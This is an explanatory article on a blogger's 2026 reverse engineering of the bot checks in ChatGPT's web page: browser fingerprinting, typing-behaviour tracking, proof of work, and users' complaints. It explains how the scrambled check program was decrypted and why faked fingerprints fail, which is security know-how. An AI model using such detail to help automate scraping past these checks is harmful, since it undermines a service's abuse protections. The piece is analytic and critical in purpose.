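# Buchodi's 2026 analysis of the bot checks in ChatGPT's web page

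## What was published, and how websites check for bots

On 29 March 2026, a computer-security blogger who writes as Buchodi published a post titled "ChatGPT Won't Let You Type Until Cloudflare Reads Your React State". ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the AI company OpenAI, and Cloudflare is a company that handles traffic between websites and their visitors. Buchodi decrypted 377 samples of a program that runs unseen in a user's browser when the user sends ChatGPT a message, and reported that it checks 55 properties of the browser, the network connection and ChatGPT's own page. According to Buchodi, passing the check requires both a real browser and a ChatGPT page that has fully started up inside it.

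Buchodi reverse engineered the page, which means working out how a program functions by studying the finished product, without its maker's plans. Outsiders have few other ways to understand ChatGPT's web page. Dennis Brotzky, who analyzed it for performance.dev's *Reverse Engineering ChatGPT Web* (2026), found that OpenAI had published almost nothing about it.

The security vendor Penligent dates Buchodi's analysis to 29 March 2026, and a thread about it opened that day on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Within two hours the link had 139 points there, according to a copy of the thread on frontpage, a separate site for reading Hacker News. By then, an OpenAI employee who posts as MyNameIsNickT had replied. Buchodi added a note to the post on 2 April. The Japanese news site GIGAZINE reported the story on 2 May, which is why some references wrongly date the analysis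 to May. By July, Brotzky's general account of how ChatGPT's page works mentioned the finding in a single sentence that attributes the program to Cloudflare, an attribution that is disputed.

Some of the first readers did not think the post was news. One commenter in the frontpage copy had assumed that every sophisticated bot detector tests whether a page's code has run. Another skimmed the post for a punchline and found none. Several complained that a language model had written the text, which may be true but doesn't affect whether the findings are right. More usefully, a reader replying to MyNameIsNickT asked whether the page stops people from typing, as the title says, or only from sending.

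### Why a free chatbot attracts bots

A bot is software that uses a website automatically. Many bots are harmless or useful, such as the ones that index pages for search engines. Bots make roughly 57% of all web requests, according to a Cloudflare figure reported in SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026), though Cloudflare sells protection against bots and has no reason to understate the number.

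A site that serves finished articles spends almost nothing on each extra visit, so bots become a problem mainly when they arrive in great numbers. A chatbot, however, computes every answer from scratch on expensive graphics processors (GPUs), so each request costs money whether or not a person reads the reply.

Anyone can ask ChatGPT a question at chatgpt.com without an account, and Brotzky puts the site's audience at roughly a billion people. OpenAI also charges software developers to use its models in their programs through an interface called an API. A script that submits questions to the free page and copies the answers would get for free what those developers pay for. One of the first commenters in the frontpage copy, simonw, guessed that preventing this was the whole reason for the checks, and an OpenAI employee gave a similar reason in the same thread.

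A company can avoid much of the problem by requiring visitors to log in. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, does this for its chatbot Claude, and performance.dev points out that it has less abuse to deal with as a result. OpenAI chose to let people use its free page without logging in, so it needs a way to tell people from scripts without putting people off.

### From puzzles to silent checks

For a long time, websites usually checked for bots with a puzzle. According to The Hindu, Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford of Carnegie Mellon University coined the word CAPTCHA in 2000. It stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A machine judges the answers, whereas in Alan Turing's original test a person judges whether the other party in a conversation is a machine. The visitor reads a line of warped letters or picks out the photographs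 that contain a fire hydrant, and the site lets in anyone who answers correctly.

People who solve the puzzle correctly also lose some time. When Cloudflare (2022) launched its replacement for CAPTCHAs, it aimed to save internet users 500 years of puzzle-solving every day. Bushell-Embling (2022), in *Cloudflare releases alternative to CAPTCHAs*, reports that visitors had spent an average of 32 seconds on each challenge. Together, these figures imply nearly 500 million puzzles a day. Tatoris, Wolters and colleagues, in *Announcing Turnstile, a user-friendly, privacy-preserving alternative to CAPTCHA*, quote the CAPTCHA's creator, who came to regret "frittering away, in ten-second increments, millions of hours" of human thought.

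Turnstile, which Cloudflare announced on 28 September 2022, checks for bots without a puzzle. It runs a series of small tests in the background, written in JavaScript, the language of programs that web pages run in a browser. The tests gather signs of whether the browser is an ordinary one and whether a human seems to be using it. Cloudflare had already used the same technology to cut its own use of CAPTCHAs by 91%, according to Tatoris and colleagues, and Bushell-Embling reports that the average challenge fell from 32 seconds to one. Cloudflare issued these figures itself to launch a product, but it is hard to doubt that the tests save visitors time, since people spend hardly any time on a test they never see.

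Unlike a puzzle, which takes effort the user is aware of, a silent check collects information from the browser without the user seeing the check or the information. Tatoris and colleagues still presented Turnstile as the more private choice. They argued that Google, the dominant supplier of CAPTCHAs with 98% of the market, was fundamentally an advertising company, whereas Cloudflare earned its money by protecting websites. The dispute over Buchodi's analysis is partly about how much users can rely on that kind of assurance.

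Silent checks have since spread widely. In *The most-seen UI on the Internet* (2026), Cloudflare counts 2.14 billion challenges a day in 2023, 3 billion in 2024 and 5.35 billion in 2025. By February 2026 the figure was 7.67 billion. That total includes both Turnstile and the full-page security screens that Cloudflare shows before some sites load, which presumably explains why Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, put Turnstile alone at nearly 3 billion runs a day.

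OpenAI writes in its help page *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT* that users may still see "game-like puzzles" on the website and in the phone apps, and that an occasional one is normal. A ChatGPT user may therefore face both these puzzles and the kind of test Buchodi examined, which shows nothing on the screen.

In July 2026 Cloudflare released Precursor, a silent check that, as SiliconANGLE describes it, follows a visitor's behaviour through a whole session instead of testing once on arrival. Another approach would use browsers to verify that their users are legitimate. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft were working on a way to verify legitimate traffic without tracking anyone. This was still a plan at the time. According to Cloudflare, the partners had committed to developing a protocol and submitting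 it as a standard.

### What a check looks at, and what it sends back

A silent check uses the browser fingerprint, a set of facts about a browser and device that together help to recognise it or to judge whether it is genuine. These facts typically include screen size, time zone, installed fonts and the model of the graphics card. Thousands of people share any one of them, but far fewer share the whole combination, so advertisers can use fingerprints to follow a person from site to site. Bot detection depends more on whether the facts agree with one another. For example, a browser that identifies itself as Safari on an iPhone should not report a screen as wide as a desktop monitor.

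A site may check for a headless browser, which is a browser that software runs without displaying a window. Headless browsers have many legitimate uses. A shop's developers might use one to test every night that the "buy" button on the checkout page still works. The same tool can also open a chatbot's page and submit questions all day. Simpler bots don't use a browser. They request the page's text from the server and never run the programs that come with it.

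The result of a check is a token, a string of characters that the browser sends along with a message. With Turnstile, for example, a visitor fills in a form, the check runs, and the browser sends a token to the website with the form. The website then checks with Cloudflare that the token is valid. Tatoris and colleagues explain that each Turnstile token works only once.

Companies would prefer that bot owners not know exactly what a check examines, but the check runs on the visitor's own computer, so anyone can look at its code. Companies commonly respond with obfuscation, which makes code hard to read without making it cryptographically secret. A programmer might rename a variable from "screen width" to "q7" and scatter one simple calculation over a dozen places. The program still works as before, but takes days to understand instead of minutes. Brotzky found a milder form of this in ChatGPT's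 page, where OpenAI has replaced the names of 556 feature switches with numbers. He attributes this to enthusiasts who search the page for products that OpenAI has not yet announced.

### How ChatGPT's page starts up

Fingerprints, tokens and obfuscation are routine in bot detection. "React State", the last part of Buchodi's title, is less familiar, and to understand it, readers need to know roughly how a modern web page starts up.

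An old-fashioned website sends a new page for every click. In a single-page application, the browser loads one page, and JavaScript then changes what is on it. In webmail, for example, opening a message changes the contents of the window but not the frame around it. React is a widely used JavaScript library for building such pages out of separate parts. In a chat page, the list of past conversations could be one part, and React would redraw only that list when the user starts a new conversation.

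In a pure single-page application, the visitor sees a blank screen until enough JavaScript has arrived. ChatGPT's page was once close to that design. According to performance.dev, after OpenAI rebuilt the page in 2024, the server sent little more than an empty shell and the browser did nearly all the drawing. Today the server draws the opening page and sends it as finished HTML, the format in which browsers receive text and layout. Brotzky measured the file for a logged-out visitor at 84 kilobytes compressed. Strictly speaking, ChatGPT therefore no longer runs in single-page mode, although JavaScript still moves the user between parts of the site without a fresh page load.

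Hydration is the step in which a page's JavaScript takes over the HTML sent by the server and makes it interactive. Until then, the HTML can show a button, but pressing it does nothing. React's documentation calls the HTML a "snapshot" that hydration turns into a working app. In ChatGPT, for example, the server first sends a static copy of the message box that looks exactly like the real one. A full text editor replaces it once the code has loaded, so the page briefly looks ready before it works.

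After hydration, the browser's memory holds data that React and its companion software use to run the page, and a program on the page can check whether that data is there. A bot that fetches the HTML but ignores the JavaScript doesn't produce it. Buchodi claims that ChatGPT's checks look for this kind of data, and so test for a running copy of ChatGPT as well as a real browser.

### Where Cloudflare comes in

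Cloudflare's main business is to act as an intermediary between websites and their visitors. A request to a site that uses Cloudflare goes first to one of the company's own machines, usually one nearby, which may answer from a stored copy, block the request as an attack, or pass it on to the site. Elmore and Wolters write that Cloudflare analyses over a trillion requests a day across more than 20% of the web. ChatGPT is among the sites that use it. In Vancouver, Brotzky received the first byte of ChatGPT's page from a Cloudflare machine within 50 to 65 milliseconds. Because requests pass through its machines, Cloudflare learns things that a program inside the browser cannot easily find out, such as the internet address a request came from.

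Turnstile is a separate product, and a website can use it without sending any traffic through Cloudflare. Site owners use it to judge whether a visitor is likely to be human. According to Cloudflare's documentation, they can have it show a checkbox when a visitor looks risky, or hide it completely. Buchodi uses the name Turnstile for the program that collects the 55 properties. That program is part of a set of checks named Sentinel in OpenAI's code. Whether Cloudflare or OpenAI wrote it is disputed, so the neutral name "fingerprint program" is safer.

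Buchodi thinks that the checks reach beyond the browser into the application itself, and that users should know what runs on their machines. OpenAI defends the checks as a way to keep scarce computing power for real people. Cloudflare maintains that Turnstile "does not access, store, or transmit user communications" or anything else that people enter on a page. Some users object to what the checks collect, and others to being locked out. For example, Cubbins (2026), in *Helium browser dev asks Cloudflare for help after latest Turnstile update*, reported on 17 November that a Turnstile update had broken verification in Helium, a small web browser, whenever the browser's fingerprinting protection was switched on.

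## What the analysis found

According to Buchodi, when someone without an account asks a question on chatgpt.com, three programs that together make up Sentinel examine the browser before ChatGPT answers. The fingerprint program collects 55 properties. The Signal Orchestrator records how the user types, scrolls and moves the pointer, and a proof-of-work program makes the browser complete a small computing task.

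Most of this checking happens before the user presses Enter. For performance.dev, Brotzky watched the page's network traffic and found that Sentinel loads in its own frame, a small separate page inside the main one. While the user is typing, the browser contacts the server once to prepare the checks and once to finish them. When the user presses Enter, the browser sends a quick request to confirm that the results are still valid, and then sends the question. A user who spent ten seconds typing would not notice a check that took one second.

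This order of events seems to conflict with the title of Buchodi's post, which says ChatGPT won't let anyone type until the check is done. In the thread under MyNameIsNickT's comment, the reader electroly objected that the post shows only a network request made after the application has loaded. It doesn't show that the page blocks typing until the reply arrives. Brotzky's findings support the objection, since he found a setting that delays much of the page's other code until the message box works. The rest of the analysis covers what the browser sends with a message, so it doesn't depend on the title being right.

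### A program in a private language

The fingerprint program reaches the browser as about 28,000 characters of apparent gibberish. The text is different for every request, even when the same person asks the same question twice.

A browser cannot run this text by itself, so ChatGPT's page includes an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in another language. In this case, the language was made for these checks. Each instruction is a tiny step, such as looking up the width of the screen or storing that number for later. Whoever runs the checks can examine something new by sending different instructions, without changing the page's own code.

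Buchodi unscrambled the samples and found that each contained one program inside another. The outer program has 89 instructions, which unpack and start the inner program. The inner program examines the 55 properties. It ranged from 417 to 580 instructions across the samples, with a mean of 480, or about nine per property. The variation in length may be deliberate, since a program that keeps changing is harder for bot owners to recognise automatically.

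When the inner program finishes, it packs the data it collected into a token and scrambles the token too. The browser sends the token with the question about eggs, and the server unscrambles the token and decides what to do with the question.

Buchodi could study every step before the final decision, which takes place on a server that outsiders can't see. The analysis therefore shows what the program collects, but not how much each property counts or whether one bad value is enough to block a message.

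### What the browser gives away

Most of the 55 properties describe the browser and the device it runs on. Buchodi groups them under headings such as graphics, screen, hardware, measured text and storage.

The graphics properties include the maker and model of the graphics card. On a home computer, the browser normally reports a real card or chip. Rented servers often have neither, so a browser there draws everything in software and may report that software instead. This is a useful clue because a bot that submits thousands of questions is more likely to run on a rented server than on a laptop.

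Screen and hardware properties can be just as useful for detecting bots. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites and sent 12 automation tools to visit them. Six were web agents, AI programs that browse the web on a user's behalf. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool in the study did. It also reported 13 processor cores, which few home computers have. Another agent, Skyvern, reported 32, and the cloud version of a third, BrowserUse, reported between 2 and 64.

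These clues come from the rented machine and have little to do with the agent. When the researchers ran tools on their own eight-core laptops, the tools reported eight cores. The count would have been the same for a person using the same laptop, so it can't distinguish a person from a tool there.

To measure text, a program puts some words on the page and checks how much room they take up. The same sentence at the same size is slightly wider in some fonts than in others, so the measurement hints at which fonts the computer has. If a browser identifies itself as running on Windows but its text has the dimensions it would have on a Linux server, something is wrong with that identification.

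The storage properties concern the space a browser sets aside for websites' data. A regular visitor's browser usually has some data there already. Some automation tools start every visit with a clean session, and Fayolle and colleagues found that BrowserUse and Crawl4AI do this by default. But a person who opens a private window also starts with a clean session, so a check that treated empty storage as proof of a bot would lock out many real people.

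Each of these facts is easy to fake, but faking dozens of them consistently is hard. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan and Shafiq bought traffic from 20 services that promised realistic and undetectable visits, and recorded half a million requests. The bots had altered their fingerprints, but the altered facts often contradicted one another. Some fingerprints combined two properties that no single device could have. In other cases, a property that should have stayed the same changed between visits.

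Stealth features can make an automated tool easier to detect. Crawl4AI has a stealth mode that changes how the browser identifies itself, and Fayolle and colleagues found that this produced combinations of characteristics that genuine visitors rarely show. Using browser characteristics alone, their software could tell with 93% accuracy whether a visit came from a person or a tool, and which tool. However, all the human visits came from two Linux laptops. The public uses thousands of kinds of device, including old phones, as well as unusual browsers, and some of these will look suspicious even when a person is using them.

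### Where the connection comes from

The second group of properties describes the network connection and includes the visitor's city, region, latitude and longitude. Cloudflare estimates these from the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so the browser doesn't have to ask the user for them. The coordinates are therefore approximate, unlike a phone's GPS reading. Cloudflare documents a setting that adds this information to each request before passing the request to a website's server.

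A program in the browser cannot normally see this information, so the server presumably copies it into the page for the fingerprint program to read. Consistent with this, performance.dev found that ChatGPT's page arrives with the visitor's region in its start-up data.

According to Buchodi, these properties show whether a request came through Cloudflare's network in the usual way. They can also reveal a mismatch between a browser's time zone and the location of its connection. A visitor whose browser is set to Tokyo time but connects from a data centre in Ohio may be a bot, or may be someone in Japan whose employer routes all its traffic through Ohio. Location is therefore weak evidence unless other facts also suggest a bot.

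Fayolle and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried to identify tools from their IP addresses and network providers alone, with an accuracy of only about 60%. An agent on someone's laptop has the same address as its owner, and two of the cloud services connected through addresses that appeared to belong to ordinary homes. Adding the browser facts and details of how each tool sets up an encrypted connection raised the accuracy to 99.3%. This supports Buchodi's view that a check gains a lot by combining different kinds of evidence, at least for this small collection of tools. The study didn't test whether data from inside a running application would help, though Buchodi considers that data the most important part of the analysis.

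### Traces of a running application

Three of the 55 properties belong to ChatGPT's own page rather than to the browser or the connection. One is a record kept by React Router, the library that controls which part of the application is on the screen. Another is the data the application has loaded for that part. The third is start-up information specific to ChatGPT, which according to performance.dev includes whether the visitor has logged in, their language and the settings of the site's feature switches.

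A bot that only pretends to be a browser illustrates why Buchodi thinks these checks matter so much. Its owner has prepared a list of plausible answers, such as a screen width of 1,920 pixels, a common graphics card and a clock set to the right time zone for the connection. With enough care, the owner can make all the answers consistent. The bot requests ChatGPT's page, receives the fingerprint program and supplies the answers from the list.

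Answering from a list works for checks on the browser, because browsers are all fairly similar and the people who write such tools know what checks usually test. But according to Buchodi, the three application properties exist only once ChatGPT's page has started up, and this bot never starts it. The list has no entry for them, so the bot returns nothing where a real visitor's browser would return data. Even a perfect imitation of a browser would fail without running the application.

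Hydration doesn't change how the page looks, so a check has to read this evidence from the browser's memory. According to React's reference page for *hydrateRoot*, the function that performs hydration, the application must first produce exactly the same output as the server.

Buchodi's claim may go a little too far, however. performance.dev found that the router's record and the start-up package are already in the page the server sends, before React has done anything. If the fingerprint program checks only that they exist, finding them shows that the browser has processed the page, but not that hydration has finished. If the program also examines what React has done with the data, it can show more. Either way, the test would catch bots that run none of the page's programs.

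It is also unclear where the fingerprint program runs. Brotzky thinks that Sentinel has its own frame so that it can examine the browser in isolation from the application, but a completely isolated frame could not read the application's data. If Buchodi is right about the three traces, at least part of Sentinel must have access to the main page.

### Scrambled, with the key attached

Buchodi unscrambled all 377 samples of the fingerprint program. In the browser's developer tools, the program appears as 28,000 meaningless characters, so a user could not search it for words like "screen" or "city" to find out what it checks.

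Buchodi could decrypt the programs because the keys travel in the same exchange. The encryption hides a program from a casual look, but not from someone who examines the exchange closely enough to find the key. Once they know where to find it, they can decrypt the next 376 programs without much trouble. Changing the encryption for every request doesn't prevent this, because the new key is always sent with the program.

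The designers had little choice but to send the keys in some form, because the interpreter is on the user's computer and has to unscramble the program to run it. Ordinary encryption protects a message between two people from a third party, but here the recipient is also the person the sender wants to hide it from.

In the thread under MyNameIsNickT's comment, a programmer who posts as mike_hearn wrote that he had developed the first version of Google's equivalent of these checks. He said that Google's program computes a constantly changing key from the browser environment, whereas ChatGPT's contains its key. Google's approach makes the key harder to find because an analyst can't just read it from the data. A program that imitates a browser imperfectly would also compute the wrong key, so the unscrambling also tests the browser. But an analyst can still study a genuine browser, which must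 be able to compute the right key, so the method delays analysis longer than ChatGPT's does without making the program secret.

Buchodi accepts that the scrambling has practical uses. It hides the list of properties from casual observers, and it gives every request a different token, so a bot can't save one and reuse it. When the program changes, a bot owner who has worked out the old version may also have to redo some of the work. For a service as large as ChatGPT, slowing down the less determined bot owners may well be worth the trouble.

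### Recording how people type

The Signal Orchestrator tracks the user's key presses, pointer movements, clicks, scrolling and pasting. From these it calculates measures such as the time between keystrokes, the speed of the pointer and how long the user has been idle. Buchodi counted 271 instructions in it and 36 properties that it updates while the page is open.

A person types "how long do I boil an egg" in an uneven rhythm. They may type "how" quickly, hesitate before "boil" and go back to fix a mistake. Their pointer moves to the message box in a curve. A simple script puts the whole sentence in the box at once, or types it with exactly 50 milliseconds between letters, and may never move the pointer.

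But some people's behavior can also resemble a script's. Someone who writes a long question in a word processor and pastes it into ChatGPT produces hardly any keystrokes. A blind user with a screen reader may never touch a mouse, and dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once. Buchodi describes what the Signal Orchestrator records but could not see how the server uses the data, so the analysis doesn't show whether such users are treated as suspected bots.

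Behaviour may nevertheless be better evidence than the browser's description of itself. Fayolle and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wang and colleagues that suggested this after testing both on web agents, including ChatGPT Agent. Agents that run in a real browser on a real laptop have genuine browser details, but they use the page differently from the laptop's owner.

Buchodi pays much less attention to the Signal Orchestrator than to the three application traces. From a user's point of view, the Signal Orchestrator seems to deserve more attention than the traces. Most people would be more surprised to learn that a website times their keystrokes than that it checks whether its own code has loaded. The technique is not unique to ChatGPT, since Turnstile also looks for signs of human behaviour.

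### A million puzzles in under two hours

Sentinel's third program sets a proof of work. This relies on the fact that some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains in its account of bot detection. Finding the combination of a bicycle lock may take hundreds of attempts, but anyone who has the right number can show in a second that it works. A server can use a mathematical version of this to make every visitor do some computing before the server does any itself. Someone who asks one question hardly notices the extra work, but someone who wants to ask a million has to do it a million times.

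Proof of work goes back to efforts to stop spam and to defend servers against floods of connections. It is appealing because it requires no action from the visitor and, in its pure form, reveals no personal information. Buchodi found that in ChatGPT's version the browser also submits 25 fields of information about itself with the solution, so the check is a second, smaller fingerprint as well as a computing task.

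Seven of the 25 fields are detection flags, each a yes-or-no sign of something suspicious. All seven were zero in all 100 samples that Buchodi examined. One would expect zeros from ordinary visitors, so these samples provide little evidence about whether the flags ever catch a bot. Finding out would require samples from bots.

The computing task is very easy. Buchodi reports that browsers solved 72% of the tasks in under 5 milliseconds. If every task took 5 milliseconds, a million messages would need 5,000 seconds of processor time, or about 1.4 hours. Renting a processor core from a cloud company costs a few cents an hour, so the total would be well under a dollar.

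The remaining 28% of tasks took longer, but Buchodi doesn't say by how much. Even if they took ten times as long, at 50 milliseconds each, a million questions would need just under five hours of computing in total. The answers would be worth far more than that computing time to anyone who wants them. On this evidence, Buchodi is right that proof of work is not ChatGPT's main defence.

Running the page takes much more processor time than solving the puzzles. performance.dev found that a first visit to chatgpt.com loads more than a hundred separate pieces of JavaScript. If starting the page took one second of processor time, a million fresh starts would take about 278 hours, or 200 times as long as the puzzles. The real ratio depends on the computer and on how many messages a bot sends each time it starts the page. Still, the difference helps explain why a check for a running application could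 deter bots more than the puzzle does, since a bot that has to run the application loses most of the savings that made it cheap to operate.

The server could make the puzzles harder. If they took 100 times as long, each message would need half a second, and a million would need about 139 hours. But real users would have to solve them too. A person with a cheap phone might wait several seconds for each question, while a bot owner could rent a faster processor. Cloudflare, which includes proof of work among Turnstile's tests, says it can adjust the difficulty of a challenge to the individual request. A website could then give hard puzzles to suspicious visitors and easy ones to everyone else, but it would need a way other than the puzzle to decide who is suspicious.

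The free program Anubis makes visitors solve a puzzle before they can enter a website. Fayolle and colleagues note that its own documentation recommends combining this kind of proof of work with stronger methods such as fingerprinting. ChatGPT's checks combine proof of work with fingerprinting.

The analysis does not show how hard ChatGPT's puzzles could become, because Buchodi gives a figure for their "difficulty" but no unit. The figure might be the expected number of attempts, or a setting whose meaning only the server's programmers know. The measured times are more useful, since they show how long the tasks took in practice.

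A visitor's browser may also have to solve more than one puzzle. performance.dev describes a proof-of-work challenge from Cloudflare that starts as soon as the page loads, in addition to Sentinel. This is compatible with Buchodi's account, since Cloudflare can challenge the browser when it arrives and Sentinel can challenge it again before the user sends a message. Buchodi's figures cover only the Sentinel puzzle, so they may not measure all the work the browser has to do.

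### Two conclusions

Buchodi's first broad conclusion is that bot detection has moved from the browser to the application. In the past, a tool that imitated Chrome well enough could visit many websites. That imitation is not enough to pass a check for ChatGPT's own internal data. Someone who wants to automate ChatGPT has to tailor the tool to ChatGPT, and may have to start again whenever OpenAI rebuilds its page.

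Bot detection has extended into the application rather than moved there. Only three of the 55 properties come from the application, and the other 52 are about the browser and the network. Sentinel also has two other programs, neither of which depends mainly on the application's data. The three application properties could still be important if the server rejects every message that lacks them. Buchodi's samples can't show whether it does, because they don't include the server's decision process.

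The second conclusion is that policy, not cryptography, sets the privacy boundary. Whoever generates the fingerprint program knows its keys and can read what it sends back. The scrambling therefore doesn't stop them from learning a user's city or graphics card, keeping that information, or linking it to an account. Only their own decision or the law would prevent them from doing so.

A change of policy would be enough to reveal the data that ChatGPT's checks collect. An encrypted messaging app such as Signal has stronger protection, because the company that runs it carries users' messages but doesn't have the keys to read them. New management or a new privacy policy at Signal would therefore not reveal the messages it has already carried.

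Buchodi is right about this, though the same is true of almost any bot check and most other information people send to websites. A shop that asks for a delivery address, for example, can read the address. The scrambling in ChatGPT's page was presumably meant only to slow down bot owners, not to protect users from the company that receives their data. A user reassured by the word "encrypted" would have misunderstood the purpose of the encryption. Users need to know which company can read the results, which is disputed, and how easily 55 facts about a browser can identify the person using it.

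## Why OpenAI runs the checks, and what users object to

OpenAI's only known answer to Buchodi's analysis is a pair of short comments on Hacker News. In the first, MyNameIsNickT said that his name is Nick and that he works at OpenAI on Integrity, a common industry name for work against misuse. He wrote that the checks protect OpenAI's products from bots, fraud and scraping (automated copying of website material, usually in bulk). He said a big reason for this work is that OpenAI wants to keep ChatGPT open to people who don't pay or log in. He also said his team tries to make sure that limited GPUs go to real users.

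There is only his word for who he is. The account was brand new, and another commenter, driverdan, asked how anyone could know it wasn't a bot sent to defend the company. His comment fits OpenAI's help page on CAPTCHAs, where the company says the puzzles are meant to reduce bots and spam so that ChatGPT stays fast and available, but a hoaxer could have read that page too. His reasons are plausible whoever wrote them. The doubt about his identity matters more for his claims about the effect on users, because only an insider could know whether those are true.

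MyNameIsNickT wrote that OpenAI watches how long the page takes to load, how soon an answer begins to appear and how much data the browser downloads. He said the checks have a negligible effect for most people and that only "a very small percentage" may notice a slight delay, but he gave no figures. ChatGPT's site has roughly a billion users, so a tenth of one percent would be a million people.

He also said that OpenAI continually evaluates "precision" to keep false positives down. A false positive is a real person wrongly treated as a bot, and precision normally means the share of flagged visitors who are bots. If the checks flagged ten million visitors with an excellent precision of 99%, they would still wrongly flag 100,000 people. OpenAI may also find precision hard to measure, since a person who fails a check and gives up leaves much the same record as a bot that fails it.

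### Checks on paying customers

The first comment justified the checks as a way to keep free access open, so a reader called mehov asked whether OpenAI also runs them on logged-in users. MyNameIsNickT said it does, for basically the same reason. He wrote that being logged in is a useful signal but doesn't fully prevent automation or account abuse.

This is hard to dispute for free accounts. If logging in switched off the checks, bots would create accounts, as matsemann pointed out under MyNameIsNickT's comment. Paid accounts are different because a bot owner would have to buy each one. In the same thread, zamadatix argued that customers who stay within the limits of the plan they paid for are using the service, not abusing it. On this view, OpenAI should state the limits, enforce them and otherwise leave subscribers alone.

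A limit would deal with subscribers who send too many messages, but it wouldn't identify who is sending them. Someone with a stolen password can stay within the limit, and so can several people sharing one subscription. OpenAI seems to have both cases in mind, because its *Troubleshooting ChatGPT Error Messages* advises users who see a warning about suspicious activity to change their password and make sure they aren't sharing the account. A subscriber called SilasX, whose account is tied to a very old email address, asked why OpenAI doesn't contact the owner if it thinks someone has broken in. OpenAI could do that, but it would hardly help when the owner has chosen to share the account.

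Another commenter, gruez, defended the checks. When ChatGPT first launched, people had to sign up and verify a phone number, and gruez considers a browser fingerprint the lesser evil. This is a good argument for users who stay logged out, but subscribers give OpenAI a fingerprint in addition to an email address and a means of payment.

OpenAI also risks losing subscribers by checking them. In the early copy of MyNameIsNickT's thread, andy99 reported cancelling a ChatGPT subscription almost two years earlier because OpenAI kept setting puzzles "instead of letting me use the software I paid for". OpenAI therefore has a reason to check paying customers less strictly, but it has not said whether it does.

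### VPNs, Firefox and endless verification

A virtual private network, or VPN, passes a user's traffic through another company's server, so websites see the server's address instead of the user's. Under MyNameIsNickT's comment, sebmellen, whose team spends well over $2,000 a month on OpenAI subscriptions, complained that ChatGPT often misbehaves or times out over a connection through the VPN provider Mullvad, even with a paid account logged in. But gruez uses a VPN together with Firefox's protection against fingerprinting, a stricter setup than most people have, and reported that ChatGPT works fine.

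Both could easily be right, because customers of a VPN share its servers' addresses. One may connect from an address that a bot used an hour earlier, and another from an address with a clean record. Home connections can have the same problem, because some internet providers put many households behind a single address. jychang blamed this for much of the trouble people have with CAPTCHAs, since one neighbour's infected computer can make the whole group look suspicious. Others in the thread replied that Cloudflare looks at much more than the address.

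Firefox users were just as divided. In the early copy of the thread, lxgr complained of "drowning in captchas" for using Firefox, and cogman10 sometimes had to solve 20 after an update. Two other Firefox users, danielheath and girvo, had no such trouble, even though girvo also runs an ad blocker. All four were talking about Cloudflare's checks across the web, so their experiences are weak evidence about ChatGPT, but they suggest that the browser alone doesn't determine how often someone gets captchas.

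On its help pages, OpenAI mostly advises people with these problems to use a more ordinary connection and browser setup. It recommends that people who often get CAPTCHAs turn off any VPN and check for unusual browser settings or extensions that interfere with the page. If the puzzles still come with every message, OpenAI asks users to send its support team a screenshot, because each puzzle shows a number that helps staff find the cause. OpenAI concedes that CAPTCHAs can be an inconvenience.

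OpenAI also suggests trying a private window, even though its empty storage can resemble an automation tool's. OpenAI would be unlikely to suggest this if empty storage alone were enough to fail the checks, so the server presumably treats it as a minor clue at most.

Some users can't follow the advice. Cloudflare may block an internet address outright, and OpenAI's *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?* lists two likely causes, a VPN or an address in a "high-risk area". OpenAI suggests turning off the VPN, waiting, or connecting from a lower-risk location if possible. Someone who lives in the high-risk area can realistically only wait. A reader called everdrive asked MyNameIsNickT whether he could imagine a world where users don't have to choose between privacy and a working page. MyNameIsNickT didn't reply, but the help pages tell anyone with a problem to turn off privacy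 tools first.

On OpenAI's user forum, people in the thread *Infinite loop for human verification I can't find solution to solve it* described passing the test repeatedly without getting through. Several were paying customers. One fixed the problem by turning off a VPN and another by clearing the browser's data and updating the browser, but others had tried most of these steps without success.

In the forum thread *Asking for Human Verification for Every Prompt*, one user reported that ChatGPT asked for verification at every message in their personal Chrome profile but never in their work profile. The user never used a VPN, had turned off all extensions and had cleared the stored data. If both profiles were on the same computer, as seems likely, something about the profile or the account must have caused the difference, rather than the device or the connection. The user said support staff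 asked for screenshots every few days and never solved the problem.

Cloudflare checks can also appear in ChatGPT's apps. In *Windows Client Issuing Cloudflare Challenge*, a user of a 2025 version of the Windows app met a Cloudflare checkbox that had never appeared before and hesitated to click it. ChatGPT's website and phone app still worked normally.

All these forum complaints are about visible tests, not the silent checks that Buchodi studied. They show that false positives happen and can last for weeks, but not how common they are, since users without problems rarely start a thread.

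OpenAI did publish a figure for one incident. On the night of 2 September, apparently in 2025, its protection against floods of malicious traffic blocked some of the JavaScript that ChatGPT's own page needs. OpenAI estimated that up to 20% of page loads failed to show responses, on and off for about three hours. The cause was badly configured rules, unrelated to Sentinel, but the incident affected far more than a very small percentage of users. OpenAI could measure the failure because it was sudden and large, whereas a check that wrongly stops the same few people every day would be much harder to notice.

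### Slow pages

Many replies to MyNameIsNickT were about slowness. The user halflife, on a recent iPhone and a MacBook Pro, said typing lagged so badly in one long chat that they had to consider whether each new message was worth sending. SilasX lost 15% of a phone's battery in about ten minutes. Another user, leros, had switched to a competitor and blamed the checks.

The checks are probably not the main cause of the lag. All three described long conversations, and leros said that the page was usable only in a new, short chat. A check that runs once per message should take about as long for the hundredth message as for the first, but the page has more text to manage as the chat grows. OpenAI recommends starting a new chat if a long one becomes slow. Another reader, mort96, looked at what the page sends while someone types and found only requests for autocomplete suggestions. The Signal Orchestrator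 does a little work at each key press, so it could add to the lag, but nobody in the thread measured how much.

Proof of work is an even less likely cause. When huertouisj pasted very long texts into ChatGPT, the computer's fans ran for about five seconds before the message was sent, and huertouisj wondered whether the browser was solving a puzzle. Most of the puzzles Buchodi timed took only milliseconds.

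### Whether users have to wait before they can type

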